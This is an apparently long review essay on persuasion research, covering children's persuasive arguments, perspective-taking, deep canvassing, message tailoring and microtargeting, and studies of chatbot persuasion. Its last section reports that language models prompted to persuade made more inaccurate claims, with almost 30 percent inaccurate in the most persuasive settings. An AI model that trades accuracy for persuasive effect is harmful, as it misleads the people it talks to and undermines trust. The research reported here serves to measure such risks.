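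Labels on paid content can test how recognizing an advertisement affects readers, because they identify the advertisement without adding anything new about the product. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, pooled 61 papers and found that such labels lower both credibility and people's opinion of the brand. Research on persuasion knowledge in general suggests similar effects, although *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), another meta-analysis, notes that the findings vary considerably.

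Door-in-the-face worked about as well in Cologne as it had in Arizona 45 years earlier, so listeners don't always learn to resist old techniques. At least some people don't recognise a technique when they meet it, or recognise it and go along anyway. For example, a student who has just refused to give up two years of her free time may not ask why the next request is so modest.

### What a persuader can count on

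Only two of O'Keefe and Hoeken's 30 choices have prediction intervals that lie wholly above zero. One is disrupt-then-reframe, in which a seller might give a price in pennies and then add that it's a bargain. Its effect is large and very consistent, but the 14 studies had only 1,106 participants in total. The other is giving more evidence, which was tested in 31 studies with 4,697 participants. Blumenau and Lauderdale also found that longer arguments did somewhat better. Of seven text features, including emotional language and readability, only length clearly mattered. The amount of evidence or text may itself have acted as a cue.

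A persuader can do better by testing particular messages than by trusting a type of message. Political professionals are not good at predicting what will persuade, according to research quoted in Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*. Grow Progress sells message testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Blumenau and Lauderdale's second experiment also supports testing. The arguments that one sample had picked out as strong changed the opinions of people who had never taken part before. These arguments also tended to be strong across age groups, education levels and parties. A campaigner could therefore find good arguments by testing them on a few thousand strangers, then use them on everyone else without asking them anything. The gain would depend on the issue, since the gap across the twelve issues ranged from 19 points on the sugar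 tax to far less on surveillance powers.

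## Do human persuaders work out what their listener thinks, and are they good at it?

Most persuaders have the listener in front of them, and can try to imagine what he thinks or ask him. They can't first test their arguments on a few thousand strangers.

### Children

Karen Bartsch, a developmental psychologist, and her colleagues designed a task to find out when children start fitting their arguments to the listener. The child hears a story about a boy who refuses to brush a cat. In one version he says that cats bite, and in the other that cats are dirty. The experimenter asks the child whether to tell him that this cat is gentle or that it is clean, and the child passes by choosing the fact that answers the boy's worry. Both facts are good reasons to brush the cat, so a child who ignores what the boy believes has no reason to prefer either. Barajas, Linero and Cedeño (2019), in *Habilidades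 de persuasión en niños y niñas de 6 a 12 años*, call Bartsch's work the first direct study of how theory of mind relates to persuasion in children.

Kołodziejczyk (2012), in *Korzystanie z informacji o przekonaniach w tworzeniu argumentu perswazyjnego*, gave a similar task to 165 Polish children. In one story, a girl called Basia wants a puppy. Her father thinks it will wreck the furniture while everyone is out, and her mother thinks it will make too much noise. For some stories the children made up what Basia should say to each parent, and for others they chose between two answers. They scored a point each time the argument addressed the worry of the parent Basia was talking to. The children also took two false-belief tests like the one with Sally and Anne, and had to explain their answers.

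| Age | Invented arguments that addressed the parent's worry | Chosen arguments that did so | Children who passed both false-belief tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 62% | 13% |
| 5 | 52% | 78% | 42% |
| 6 | 57% | 81% | 76% |
| 7 | 81% | 85% | over 90% |
| 8 | 67% | 80% | over 90% |

Guessing would get half of the choices right, and the four-year-olds did only a little better. The arguments they invented themselves hardly ever mentioned the parent's worry, but by age seven, most children's arguments did. Some earlier psychologists had expected this to happen later. Robert Selman, for example, thought that children took no account of the listener's point of view until they were at least eight.

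The task is easier than most real persuasion because the parents say what worries them, so the child doesn't have to infer it or ask. A child could also do well by simply denying whatever the other person has just said, without thinking about how the parent's belief leads to the refusal. Moore and colleagues, however, consider persuasion tasks the clearest measure psychologists have of whether children understand the causes of behaviour while dealing with another person. They add that the tasks are too simple to reveal differences between adults because they offer so few options.

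If persuasion depends on theory of mind, children who are better at one should be better at the other. Kołodziejczyk found that they were, even after allowing for age. The correlation between understanding false beliefs and addressing the parent's worry was 0.32. A second study gave a wider set of tests to 88 children aged four to six, and the correlation was 0.50. Bartsch's group looked for the same link in 2007, but later researchers disagree about the result. According to Kołodziejczyk, the group found no link, and many children who understood false beliefs still chose an argument that missed the listener's worry. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (Barajas, Linero and Alarcón, 2022) lists the same study among those that found a link.

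Other researchers have let children argue freely. In *I can talk you into it*, Slaughter, Peterson and Moore (2013) asked children aged three to eight to persuade a puppet to eat broccoli or brush its teeth. The puppet refused up to three times and gave a reason each time. Children earned a point for each different argument, half a point for a bare "please", and nothing for orders. Those with higher theory-of-mind scores produced more arguments. Barajas, Linero and Cedeño report that this was true of positive arguments, such as offering a treat, but not of negative ones, such as warning about bad teeth or lost privileges. This may be because a threat requires less thought about the listener, since hardly anyone wants to lose privileges.

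Peterson and Slaughter later worked with Henry Wellman on a larger project, *Nimble negotiators* (2018), which covers 167 children aged three to twelve who held unscripted persuasive conversations. Some were deaf or autistic, and the project compared children with and without delays in developing theory of mind. In all the groups, older children used more arguments that were rich in information.

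Barajas, Linero and Alarcón studied 143 children aged six to twelve at three state schools in one city district. Each child imagined being at a friend's birthday party with one slice of cake left, and had up to three attempts to persuade the friend's mother to give it to them. Arguments about the mother or somebody else scored higher than arguments about the child's own hunger, and arguments about thoughts and feelings scored higher than arguments about material things. Persuasion scores correlated at 0.27 with overall theory-of-mind scores. The correlation was 0.32 for tests about emotions, such as whether a boy might hide his sadness from classmates who mock him. For tests about beliefs it was only 0.08, which could easily be chance.

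An earlier study of 142 schoolchildren, *Theory of mind, affective empathy, and persuasive strategies in school‐aged children*, found the opposite pattern. According to Barajas and colleagues, children in that study who understood stories about what people think used more arguments aimed at the listener, but understanding stories about emotions made no such difference. Barajas and colleagues suggest that most of the children in their own study had already mastered the belief tests, so only emotional understanding still distinguished them from one another. This is hard to reconcile with their figures, because those children averaged just 2.3 points out of 7 on the belief tests.

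All these links between theory of mind and persuasion are correlational, and even a correlation of 0.32 means that one score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. The Polish study and the cake study both controlled for age but not for language skill. The cake study included a vocabulary test, but only to check that the children were developing typically. A child who speaks well might do better both at explaining a character's beliefs and at asking for cake, and Barajas, Linero and Cedeño found that children with larger vocabularies gave more varied and better arguments.

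The scores also don't show that the children would have persuaded anyone. The experimenters had planned for the puppet and the mother to resist, and the children earned points for their arguments rather than for success. In the cake study, a child could earn top marks by telling the mother that she was an excellent cook, but this kind of flattery is a technique that would suit any mother who had just served a cake.

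### Imagining what an adult thinks

Adults are often told to put themselves in the other person's shoes. Dale Carnegie included this advice among the principles of *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested it in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), which reports 25 experiments. They first described some of the experiments to 336 people, and about 68 percent predicted that trying to take another person's perspective would help people understand that person more accurately.

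In the experiments, some participants received an instruction to imagine that they were the other person, and others did not. The tasks included judging emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from fake ones and lies from the truth, and predicting which activities a spouse would enjoy or what they thought about consumer matters. The instruction did not consistently improve accuracy on any of these tasks. If anything, accuracy fell slightly, though people sometimes became more confident in their judgments.

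The instruction did make people rely less on their own views when guessing someone else's, but this helps only if they have something better to rely on. Suppose a wife has to predict her husband's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and the couple agree on 80. If she gives her own answers, she gets 80 right. If she tries to see things his way but has no new information, and so changes 20 of her answers more or less at random, she will spoil about 16 correct answers and fix about four, which leaves her with about 68.

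Now suppose she is predicting the answers of a political opponent, and they agree on only 30 questions. Her own answers would get 30 right. Changing 20 at random would make about six right answers wrong and about 14 wrong answers right, leaving her with 38 right. She has become more accurate without understanding the opponent any better. Eyal and colleagues think this problem affects much of the earlier research. Experimenters tended to study people whose views were known to differ, such as buyers and sellers or Republicans and Democrats, and in such cases any reduction in egocentrism will look like insight.

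Trying to imagine an individual's perspective can also lead people to discard useful generalisations. In one experiment that Eyal and colleagues review, young people who took an old man's perspective relied less on stereotypes of the elderly. Stereotypes about age appear to be fairly accurate on the whole, so relying on them less may have made the participants' judgments worse. A speaker who followed Aristotle's advice and assumed that an old man was distrustful might do better than one who tried to imagine being him.

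In the last of the 25 experiments, people became more accurate when they could learn the other person's views through conversation, but not when they only imagined those views. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people judge other minds, also concludes that asking people what they think is the most widely effective way to improve accuracy. It adds that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method. If so, a persuader who has misread a listener may feel just as confident as one who has asked.

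Unlike the children's studies, these were true experiments, so they support the causal conclusion that urging people to imagine harder is not a good way to improve their guesses. People who received no instruction may already have been thinking about the other person, and the results don't show that they were bad at it.

### Bargaining

Negotiators have reason to hide how much they would concede. Several studies have found that negotiators who take the other side's perspective cooperate better and reach deals that are better for both sides. Eyal and colleagues point out that these negotiators may not have understood the other side any better. They might instead have become more willing to cooperate, or made better use of preferences they already knew about.

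Very few of these studies checked whether negotiators had understood their partners. In one that did, Gilin and colleagues found that people who took a partner's perspective were better at telling generous partners from selfish ones. However, the partners were invented, and participants counted as accurate if they agreed with the researchers' assessment of what those partners had written.

Epley, Caruso and Bazerman asked people in competitive negotiations to adopt an opponent's perspective. The instruction prompted participants to think about the opponent's motives, and they overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. In *Be Mindwise*, Epley argues that imagining the other side's point of view can drive opponents further apart, and again recommends asking and listening.

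Asking is less reliable when the answer could cost the other person money. A husband has no reason to mislead his wife about which films he likes, but a buyer who names the most he would pay will probably end up paying it. A negotiator therefore has to ask about something the other side is willing to reveal, such as whether early delivery matters more than a discount, and infer the rest. The experiments on guessing a spouse's tastes provide little evidence of how well people make such inferences.

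### Asking and listening on the doorstep

In deep canvassing, political campaigns send canvassers to people's homes to do something like what Epley recommends. The canvasser holds a longer conversation than usual, asks the voter to reflect on his own experiences, listens without judging, and often tells a personal story. In 2014, *Science* published an early study of the method by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, but Green retracted it after suspicious patterns emerged in LaCour's data. The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people* (2016) recounts how the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla helped uncover the fraud and then ran their own experiment.

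Researchers found in a field experiment that a single conversation of about ten minutes could markedly reduce prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. They and others have since run three more field experiments, in which a comparison group had a conversation that was not meant to persuade. According to an article reposted on downes.ca, these confirmed the earlier result, although the effects were small. The article advises anyone who wants to change someone's mind to be patient, ask the person to reflect on their life, and listen.

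In deep canvassing, the voter is the one who takes someone else's perspective. The canvasser encourages him to consider what life is like for a transgender person, perhaps by recalling a time when others treated him unfairly. A canvasser could ask every voter the same questions in the same order, and the voter could do all the reasoning himself. The success of deep canvassing therefore doesn't show that it works because the canvasser finds out what the voter thinks. The method also combines several ingredients, so its overall success doesn't reveal which of them matter.

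Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Porat isolated one of them in *Listen for a change* (2025). Trained canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. For each conversation, the researchers decided at random whether the canvasser would tell a story about an undocumented immigrant. They also decided at random, and separately, whether the canvasser would listen to the participant's opinions in an attentive, nonjudgmental way. This produced four kinds of conversation:

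| | Attentive listening | No attentive listening |
|---|---|---|
| **Story** | A | B |
| **No story** | C | D |

If the letters stand for the average change in attitudes, the story's effect is A − C with attentive listening and B − D without it. Listening makes the story more persuasive if

(A − C) − (B − D) > 0

If the story moved people by six points when canvassers listened and by four when they didn't, listening would add two points. A campaign could then decide whether that gain was worth the trouble of training its canvassers to listen.

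The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and both effects lasted at least five weeks. As advocates of listening expect, participants thought better of a canvasser who listened, and they thought more about the conversation. Yet the story was just as persuasive without attentive listening. Porat told Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds* that listening has clear value between people but may do less to change minds than researchers had assumed.

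This is strong evidence against the popular theory that people become easier to persuade when they feel heard. The sample was large, the researchers had registered their plans in advance, and listening clearly did affect the participants, which rules out many of the usual explanations for a failed experiment. According to the elaboration likelihood model, thinking harder helps a persuader only when the arguments are strong, so the extra thought that listening prompted may have made the story more persuasive to some people and less persuasive to others.

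The experiment did not test reasoning about the listener, however, because chance decided whether a participant heard the story. A canvasser who learned that one man worried about wages and another about crime could not use that to decide whether to tell either of them the story. Listening to someone can help a persuader by making that person more receptive and by giving the persuader information to use. The researchers measured the effect on receptiveness but left canvassers very little room to use what they learned.

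### Ability, habit and results

Adults can work out enough about a listener to persuade him, at least in a game that rewards it. In the MindGames experiments, people did moderately well against a bot whose knowledge and values they had to discover. Their ability seems to depend more on getting information than on a special talent for imagining what others think. The children's results also fit this explanation, since most seven-year-olds could answer a worry that a parent had stated.

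There is less evidence on whether people work out what their listener thinks without being told to. Eyal and colleagues note that considering someone else's point of view takes time, motivation and attention, and that people fall back on their own view when any of these runs short. A persuader defending a position is probably short of attention. If two-thirds of people believe, as Eyal's initial survey suggests, that imagining someone's perspective makes them more accurate, many conscientious persuaders will do that instead of asking. None of these studies counted how often people ask questions before they start to argue. MindGames doesn't show whether people would ask unprompted, because its players knew they lacked information they needed to win.

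Whether knowing what the listener thinks changes the outcome is the hardest of the three questions to answer from this research. The studies of children scored the children's arguments, and Eyal and colleagues scored people's guesses about what others thought, so neither measured persuasion. The negotiation studies measured outcomes but could rarely show that understanding the other side had produced them. A small change to the listening experiment would provide a better test. Every canvasser would listen attentively and have several stories available. In half of the conversations, the canvasser would choose a story after hearing what the participant thought, and in the other half, a computer would choose one at random. Any difference in persuasion would then come from what the canvassers had learned and how well they had used it.

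## How much does fitting the message to the listener add?

A persuader gains more from knowing the listener when the best message varies more from one listener to the next. If one story worked best on everyone, the canvassers in such an experiment could tell it without listening at all, and even a perfect understanding of each listener would not help them choose a better one.

Write e(i, m) for the effect of message m on listener i. The gain from tailoring, or fitting the message to the individual, is

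G = meanᵢ [ maxₘ e(i, m) ] − maxₘ [ meanᵢ e(i, m) ]

The first term is the average effect when each listener gets the message that works best on them. The second is the highest average effect that any single message has when sent to all listeners. G can't be negative, because a persuader who knows everyone's best message can still send them all the same one.

For example, a council might want residents to support a new cycle lane. Half of them care mainly about journey times and half about their children's safety. Message A is about journey times and message B is about safety. The table shows how many points each approach adds to support on a 0–100 scale.

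| | Journey-time group | Safety group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Message B for everyone | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| The better message for each group | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| The better message 70% of the time | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| The worse message for each group | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Either message on its own adds 4 points on average, and perfect matching adds 5.5, so G is 1.5. If the council guesses each resident's group correctly only 70 percent of the time, the first group averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1 and the second 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1. The overall average is 4.6, so the gain falls from 1.5 points to 0.6. At 50 percent accuracy, which is no better than chance, matching gains nothing.

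Now suppose message B moved the two groups by only 3 points and 1 point. Message A would be better for both, so G would be zero. A would still move one group three times as far as the other. The council could use that difference to decide whom to contact, but it would use message A for either group.

The formula also works for a single listener if you average over what he might think, weighting each possibility by its likelihood. Decision theorists call the result the value of information. For the daughter who wants her father to move into the flat, knowing whether he fears loneliness or interference raises her chance of persuading him by 30 percentage points.

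### Matching messages to motives

Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior*, pooled 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants, in which researchers matched messages to people's motives, such as goals, needs or values. For example, an appeal for volunteers might stress networking to people who want contacts and benefits to society to more altruistic people. Matched messages beat the comparison messages by an average of r = 0.20, or about ten points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. That is twice the median for the 30 rhetorical choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken examined. Matching on other characteristics, such as age or beliefs about risk, has usually produced averages below 0.10.

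The size of the advantage depends on which message the matched one was compared with. It was 0.30 over messages that conflicted with the listener's motives, but 0.17 over a generic message. Comparing with a conflicting message can overstate the gain from tailoring. In the cycle lane example, the better message for each group beats the worse one by three points, which is twice the true gain. The generic comparison comes closest to G, but a generic message written for an experiment may not be the best one available, so even 0.17 may be too high.

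Some of these experiments required no knowledge of the listener. In some, researchers matched the message to the product, for example by promoting chocolate for its taste and yogurt for its nutrition. In others, they put people in a particular frame of mind and then gave them a message to suit it. The average effect was 0.22 when researchers created the motive this way, 0.17 when they measured it, and 0.14 when they inferred it from something else, such as nationality. The difference between measuring and inferring was not statistically significant, so it isn't clear that measuring an individual's motives works better than guessing them from a group. These averages also come from different experiments, which may differ in other ways.

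The results also varied widely. Most of the prediction intervals ran from −0.20 or below to above 0.50, and Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimate that about one effect in ten is −0.20 or worse. Nearly two-thirds of the experiments used students. The average effect was below 0.10 among patients and people at risk of illness, whom health campaigns most want to reach.

### The cost of a bad match

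If much of the advantage of tailoring comes from avoiding messages that people dislike, a neutral message might do nearly as well. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, tested this on 1,101 Americans. Each read one of three advertisements for an invented charity that worked to reduce crime and improve relations with the police. The liberal version promised services such as education for people with criminal records, the conservative version promised neighbourhood watch groups, and the neutral version promised programmes designed with community leaders.

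Among moderate liberals, the liberal advertisement improved opinion of the charity by an estimated 0.07 standard deviations compared with the neutral one, while the conservative advertisement worsened it by 1.05. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, those are changes of about 2 and 26 points. Matched advertisements were clearly more effective than the neutral one only among people with strong political views.

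These figures show how accurate a persuader would have to be. Let g be the gain from a correct guess and l the loss from a wrong one, both measured against the neutral message. If p is the probability of guessing correctly, tailoring pays when pg > (1 − p)l, which means

p > l / (g + l)

For moderate liberals, a persuader would have to identify their politics correctly more than about 94 percent of the time (1.05 / 1.12) to do better than sending everyone the neutral advertisement.

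The advertisements described the charity's goals in openly political terms, which probably made the mismatch worse. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect smaller losses when a message simply appeals to a value that the listener holds less strongly. They also ran an experiment on volunteering at a recycling centre, in which people reacted worst to descriptions that threatened their main reasons for volunteering. This is weaker evidence about tailoring, because those descriptions changed the job as well as the appeal. For someone who volunteers to learn, a job is worse if the supervisor may give inaccurate information.

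### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy in terms of the listener's moral values, even if the speaker supports it for other reasons. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) found that American liberals saw the environment as a moral issue and conservatives did not. Newspaper opinion pieces and public-service announcements mostly focused on harm and care, which liberals held more deeply. When the researchers presented environmental protection as a matter of purity, a value that appeals mainly to conservatives, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' attitudes largely disappeared.

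If the purity message also works on liberals, a campaign can close that gap without tailoring by sending the message to everybody. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* describes a later experiment on 13,000 Americans in which a message about protecting the purity of American land had one of the larger effects on beliefs. The messages worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, and none increased donations to environmental causes.

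Attempts to repeat the original finding have had mixed results. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) reports a partial replication with 699 Turkish speakers. *Green and Good?*, a preregistered experiment on 715 Americans, tested five moral frames and found no benefit from matching them to participants' values, although participants thought mismatched messages were less effective. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) reviews similar disagreements. In one experiment, Republicans became more certain that humans cause climate change after reading about free-market solutions. In another, appeals to religious morality or economic efficiency did not make conservatives more supportive of climate policy.

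One explanation is that researchers have been guessing people's values from their politics. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) instead asked 3,455 participants about their values directly, across three experiments. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Climate messages that matched a person's top value worked modestly better across the political spectrum, while messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

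This result and the earlier finding can both be true, because conservatives may care less about harm than liberals do and still care about it more than they care about purity. A campaigner who sends purity messages to all conservatives would then often misjudge what they value most. The result supports finding out what individuals value, but the gain to a campaign is limited because a message about care would suit most people on both sides.

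### Choosing advertisements for voters

Campaigns tailored their messages long before they had data on individual voters. Druckman recounts that Harry Truman, touring by train in 1948, sent observers ahead to find out what worried people at each stop. Truman's victory doesn't show how much tailoring helped, because nobody knows how he would have done if he had given the same speech at every stop.

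Ben Tappin and colleagues made that comparison in 2023, in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes their method. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people read basic information about either a citizenship bill or a universal basic income, and some also watched one of many video advertisements for the policy. The researchers used the results to find the advertisement that worked best overall and to train a machine-learning model to predict which would work best on which people.

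In the second phase, more than 5,000 new participants saw the best single advertisement, one chosen at random, one the model chose for them, or no advertisement. The targeted advertisements were about 70 percent more persuasive than the best single one and, according to Druckman, about 200 percent more persuasive than a random one. If a random advertisement moved people by 1 point, the best single one would move them by about 1.8 points and a targeted one by 3. More than a third of the targeted advertisement's gain over the random one would come from testing to find the best single advertisement.

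Experiments that compare targeted advertisements only with randomly chosen ones can't separate the gain from targeting from the gain from choosing a better advertisement for everyone. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, used that comparison for five advertisements attacking Joe Biden, so his result can't show how much targeting would have added for a campaign that had already found its best advertisement. Many campaigns do look for their best advertisement. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed tests of 617 advertisements that 51 American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020.

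Tappin and colleagues varied the number of traits the model could use from one to four. Targeting by one trait, such as party, gave the whole benefit, and adding others, such as age or moral values, gave nothing more. The benefit differed considerably between the two policies. In a second experiment, with advertisements that covered several issues and a different set of traits, targeting did no better than showing everyone the single best advertisement.

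Extra traits might have failed to help because people in the same party respond alike, or because the model couldn't learn the differences. Suppose 1,000 people test an advertisement. One yes-or-no trait divides them into two groups of about 500, but four traits divide them into 16 groups of about 60. In groups that small, chance can easily make the wrong advertisement look best, and wrong choices offset the gain from tailoring the message, as in the cycle-lane example.

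Targeting on more traits did help in a study of energy-saving messages for people buying light bulbs. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* estimates that the best uniform message would bring buyers' average energy intensity to 1.88, where lower is better, and that targeting on twenty traits would bring it to 1.84. With ten traits, the estimates were 1.86 for targeting and 1.87 for the uniform message. Many shops may not think an improvement of 0.04 is worth asking buyers about twenty traits, but the result suggests that the limit of one trait isn't universal.

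The model in the voting experiments learned associations between advertisements and voters. It did not need to represent why a Republican found a particular advertisement convincing. Its success shows that fitting a message to the listener can make it more persuasive, but does not show that a persuader has to understand the listener.

### Listeners who move in parallel

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) presents evidence from a series of randomised experiments that partisans on both sides of a political argument move in the same direction, by about the same amount, when they receive the same information. They may still disagree afterwards because they started far apart. This contradicts what many people assume, that a message that persuades one side will drive the other further away. In his earlier dissertation, Coppock (2016) searched 20 experiments for any group that moved against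 the information and found none, whether he sorted people by demographics, prior attitudes or combinations of the two.

If each message moved all listeners by the same amount, the same message would be best for everyone, and G would be zero. If each message's effect varies only a little between listeners, G must be small too. Suppose each message's effect on any listener is within half a point of that message's average. The best message for a particular listener can then beat its own average by at most half a point, and its average can't be higher than that of the best single message. So perfect tailoring could add at most half a point.

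This and the 70 percent advantage that Tappin and colleagues found can both be true if the advertisements have small effects. If the best single advertisement moves people by 1 point, a targeted one that does 70 percent better moves them by 1.7. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, that could happen if one advertisement moved Democrats by 1.7 points and Republicans by 0.3, and another did the reverse. Everyone would still move in the same direction, and a gap of 1.4 points is easy to miss. If the best single advertisement moved people by 3 points, the gap would have to be about 4 points, which is harder to reconcile with Coppock's claim. Small differences between listeners may also explain why AI-customized messages were no more persuasive than a generic one in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*.

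Coppock's finding is strongest for the kinds of people he compared. He could have missed differences between two Republicans of the same age, one worried about wages and the other about crime. His finding therefore applies more to campaigns that know each voter's age and party than to a persuader who has asked the voter what bothers him.

### Appeals that put people off

In the definitions chapter of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock also limits the claim by not counting group cues as persuasive information. A group cue indicates whose side a message is on, and people respond to such cues in opposite directions. Druckman describes an experiment by Flores and Coppock in which Spanish-language advertisements won candidates more support among bilingual voters than the same advertisements in English, but less among people who spoke only English. Hersh and Schaffner found that appeals to groups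 such as Latinos or born-again Christians did little to persuade members of those groups and put off people outside them.

A campaign that makes such appeals therefore has to keep them away from everyone else. In the formula, a message can change the views of listeners it wasn't meant for. If an appeal gains 3 points with each of 1,000 voters but loses 1 point with each of 4,000 others who see it, the campaign would have done better not to make it. This risk is much smaller for a persuader talking privately to one person.

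A message might also put someone off by revealing how much the sender knows about them, or by pressing too hard. The evidence on pressure is clearer. In *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, Petrova (2026) reports on a research synthesis which found that telling people what they must do makes them feel their freedom is threatened, which makes them harder to persuade. This can happen as easily with generic messages as with tailored ones.

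Warning people that political advertisements are targeted at them does not seem to remove the advantage of targeting. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people pop-up warnings alongside political advertisements that matched their personalities. The matched advertisements kept an advantage across three studies. That advantage is probably small. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000, based on people's own ratings of how persuasive the advertisements were.

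### When knowing the individual pays

Knowing the individual is most useful when people refuse for different reasons and each reason needs a different answer. One person may avoid a vaccine because she fears the side effects, while another can't get time off work. The first needs evidence that the vaccine is safe, and the second needs an evening appointment. If nearly everyone feared side effects, a clinic could give them all the same evidence.

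Even when the reasons differ, the clinic could put the safety evidence and the evening opening hours in one leaflet. If people read all of it, and neither part spoils the other in the way the facts about the flat did, the leaflet works as well as a tailored message and G is zero.

The persuader must also be able to learn the reason accurately, without spending much money or time. A campaign that already knows each voter's party may get most of the available benefit from that, and would need good evidence before paying for more detailed information. A nurse with one hesitant patient can ask in a few seconds, and if she guesses instead and is wrong, the patient may leave before she can try again.

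## What makes AI systems persuasive in conversation?

A chatbot can ask millions of people a question like the nurse's and reply to each within seconds. It is also easier to study than a human persuader, because researchers can change its instructions, or what it knows about the listener, while keeping the rest of the conversation much the same.

### People and machines

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders, with a total of 17,422 participants. The models were more persuasive by an average of 0.02 standard deviations (g), or half a point on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. The confidence interval runs from about one point in favour of people to about two points in favour of the models.

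On average, the AI systems were about as persuasive as people, but results varied widely between studies. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the model, the topic and the format together, conversations looked much more persuasive than single messages. But they estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and format made no significant difference when they tested it alone. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, so it missed later models.

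Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared four newer models with a campaign advertisement. On one issue, whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges, an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a chat with a model raised it by 20.3. The typical chat lasted seven turns, so it exposed people to far more argument than the advertisement did. A campaign might well prefer the chatbot if it could get voters to use it. The comparison doesn't show that the models argued better than a person would have in the same conversation.

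### Nineteen models and eight sets of instructions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes these conversations persuasive. The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then chatted with a model that argued for the position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated their agreement again. The persuasive chats averaged nine minutes and seven turns.

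Before the conversation started, the researchers gave the model instructions in one of eight prompts, chosen at random. In the plain prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In each of four others, they told it to present plenty of facts and evidence, to tell stories, to say that other people agree, or to use the kinds of rhetoric that Blumenau and Lauderdale had collected from Parliament. In the moral reframing prompt, they told it to appeal to the listener's core values, and in one modelled on deep canvassing, to draw out the listener's views before arguing. In the last, they described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

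The models moved people by 8.34 points with the plain prompt and by 10.60 points, or 27 percent more, with the information prompt. The next-best prompt beat the plain one by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the plain prompt, although they are the two strategies that depend most on what the listener thinks. The models may have been bad at these strategies, or asking questions may have used up turns that would otherwise have contained arguments.

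Hackenburg and colleagues also tried three ways of personalizing the conversation:

- They added the listener's initial rating and written explanation to the prompt.
- They trained models further on earlier conversations, about half of which came with personal information such as age, party and ideology.
- They used a reward model, a second model that scores 12 or 20 possible replies and picks the one most likely to persuade, and gave it the listener's personal information.

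Personalization had a small effect, adding 0.43 points on average (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added as much as one point. Using a reward model made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

The reward model is a good example of an associative model of listeners. It learned from 56,283 conversations which replies tended to come before a change of opinion. It could still favor replies that suited the listener, because it scored each one based on the conversation so far.

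### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the successful conversations worked mainly by supplying information. They measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the model made in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

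| Change | Did chance decide it? | Difference in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of plain prompt | Yes | +2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | Yes | +0.4 |
| Reward model (openly available models) | Yes | +2.3 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | Yes | +2.9 to +3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | No | +1.6 |
| One more factual claim | No | +0.3 |

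Each model received its prompt at random, so the information prompt caused the increase in persuasion. The number of claims a model made was not randomized, so the claims themselves may not explain the increase. A model told to present evidence may also sound more expert, write more or spend less time on small talk, and any of these could persuade people. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with only eight prompts to compare, the interval around it runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

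The reward model is another reason for doubt. It raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points a claim, those claims would explain about a third of a point. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better arguments or a better fit with what the listener had just said. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves estimate that information density accounts for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion that their conditions produced.

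Persuasive models were also less accurate. Across all conversations, an AI fact-checker with web search rated 81 percent of claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78 percent under other prompts to 62 percent under the information prompt, which led it to make more than 25 claims per conversation. For the models and settings that persuaded people most, almost 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

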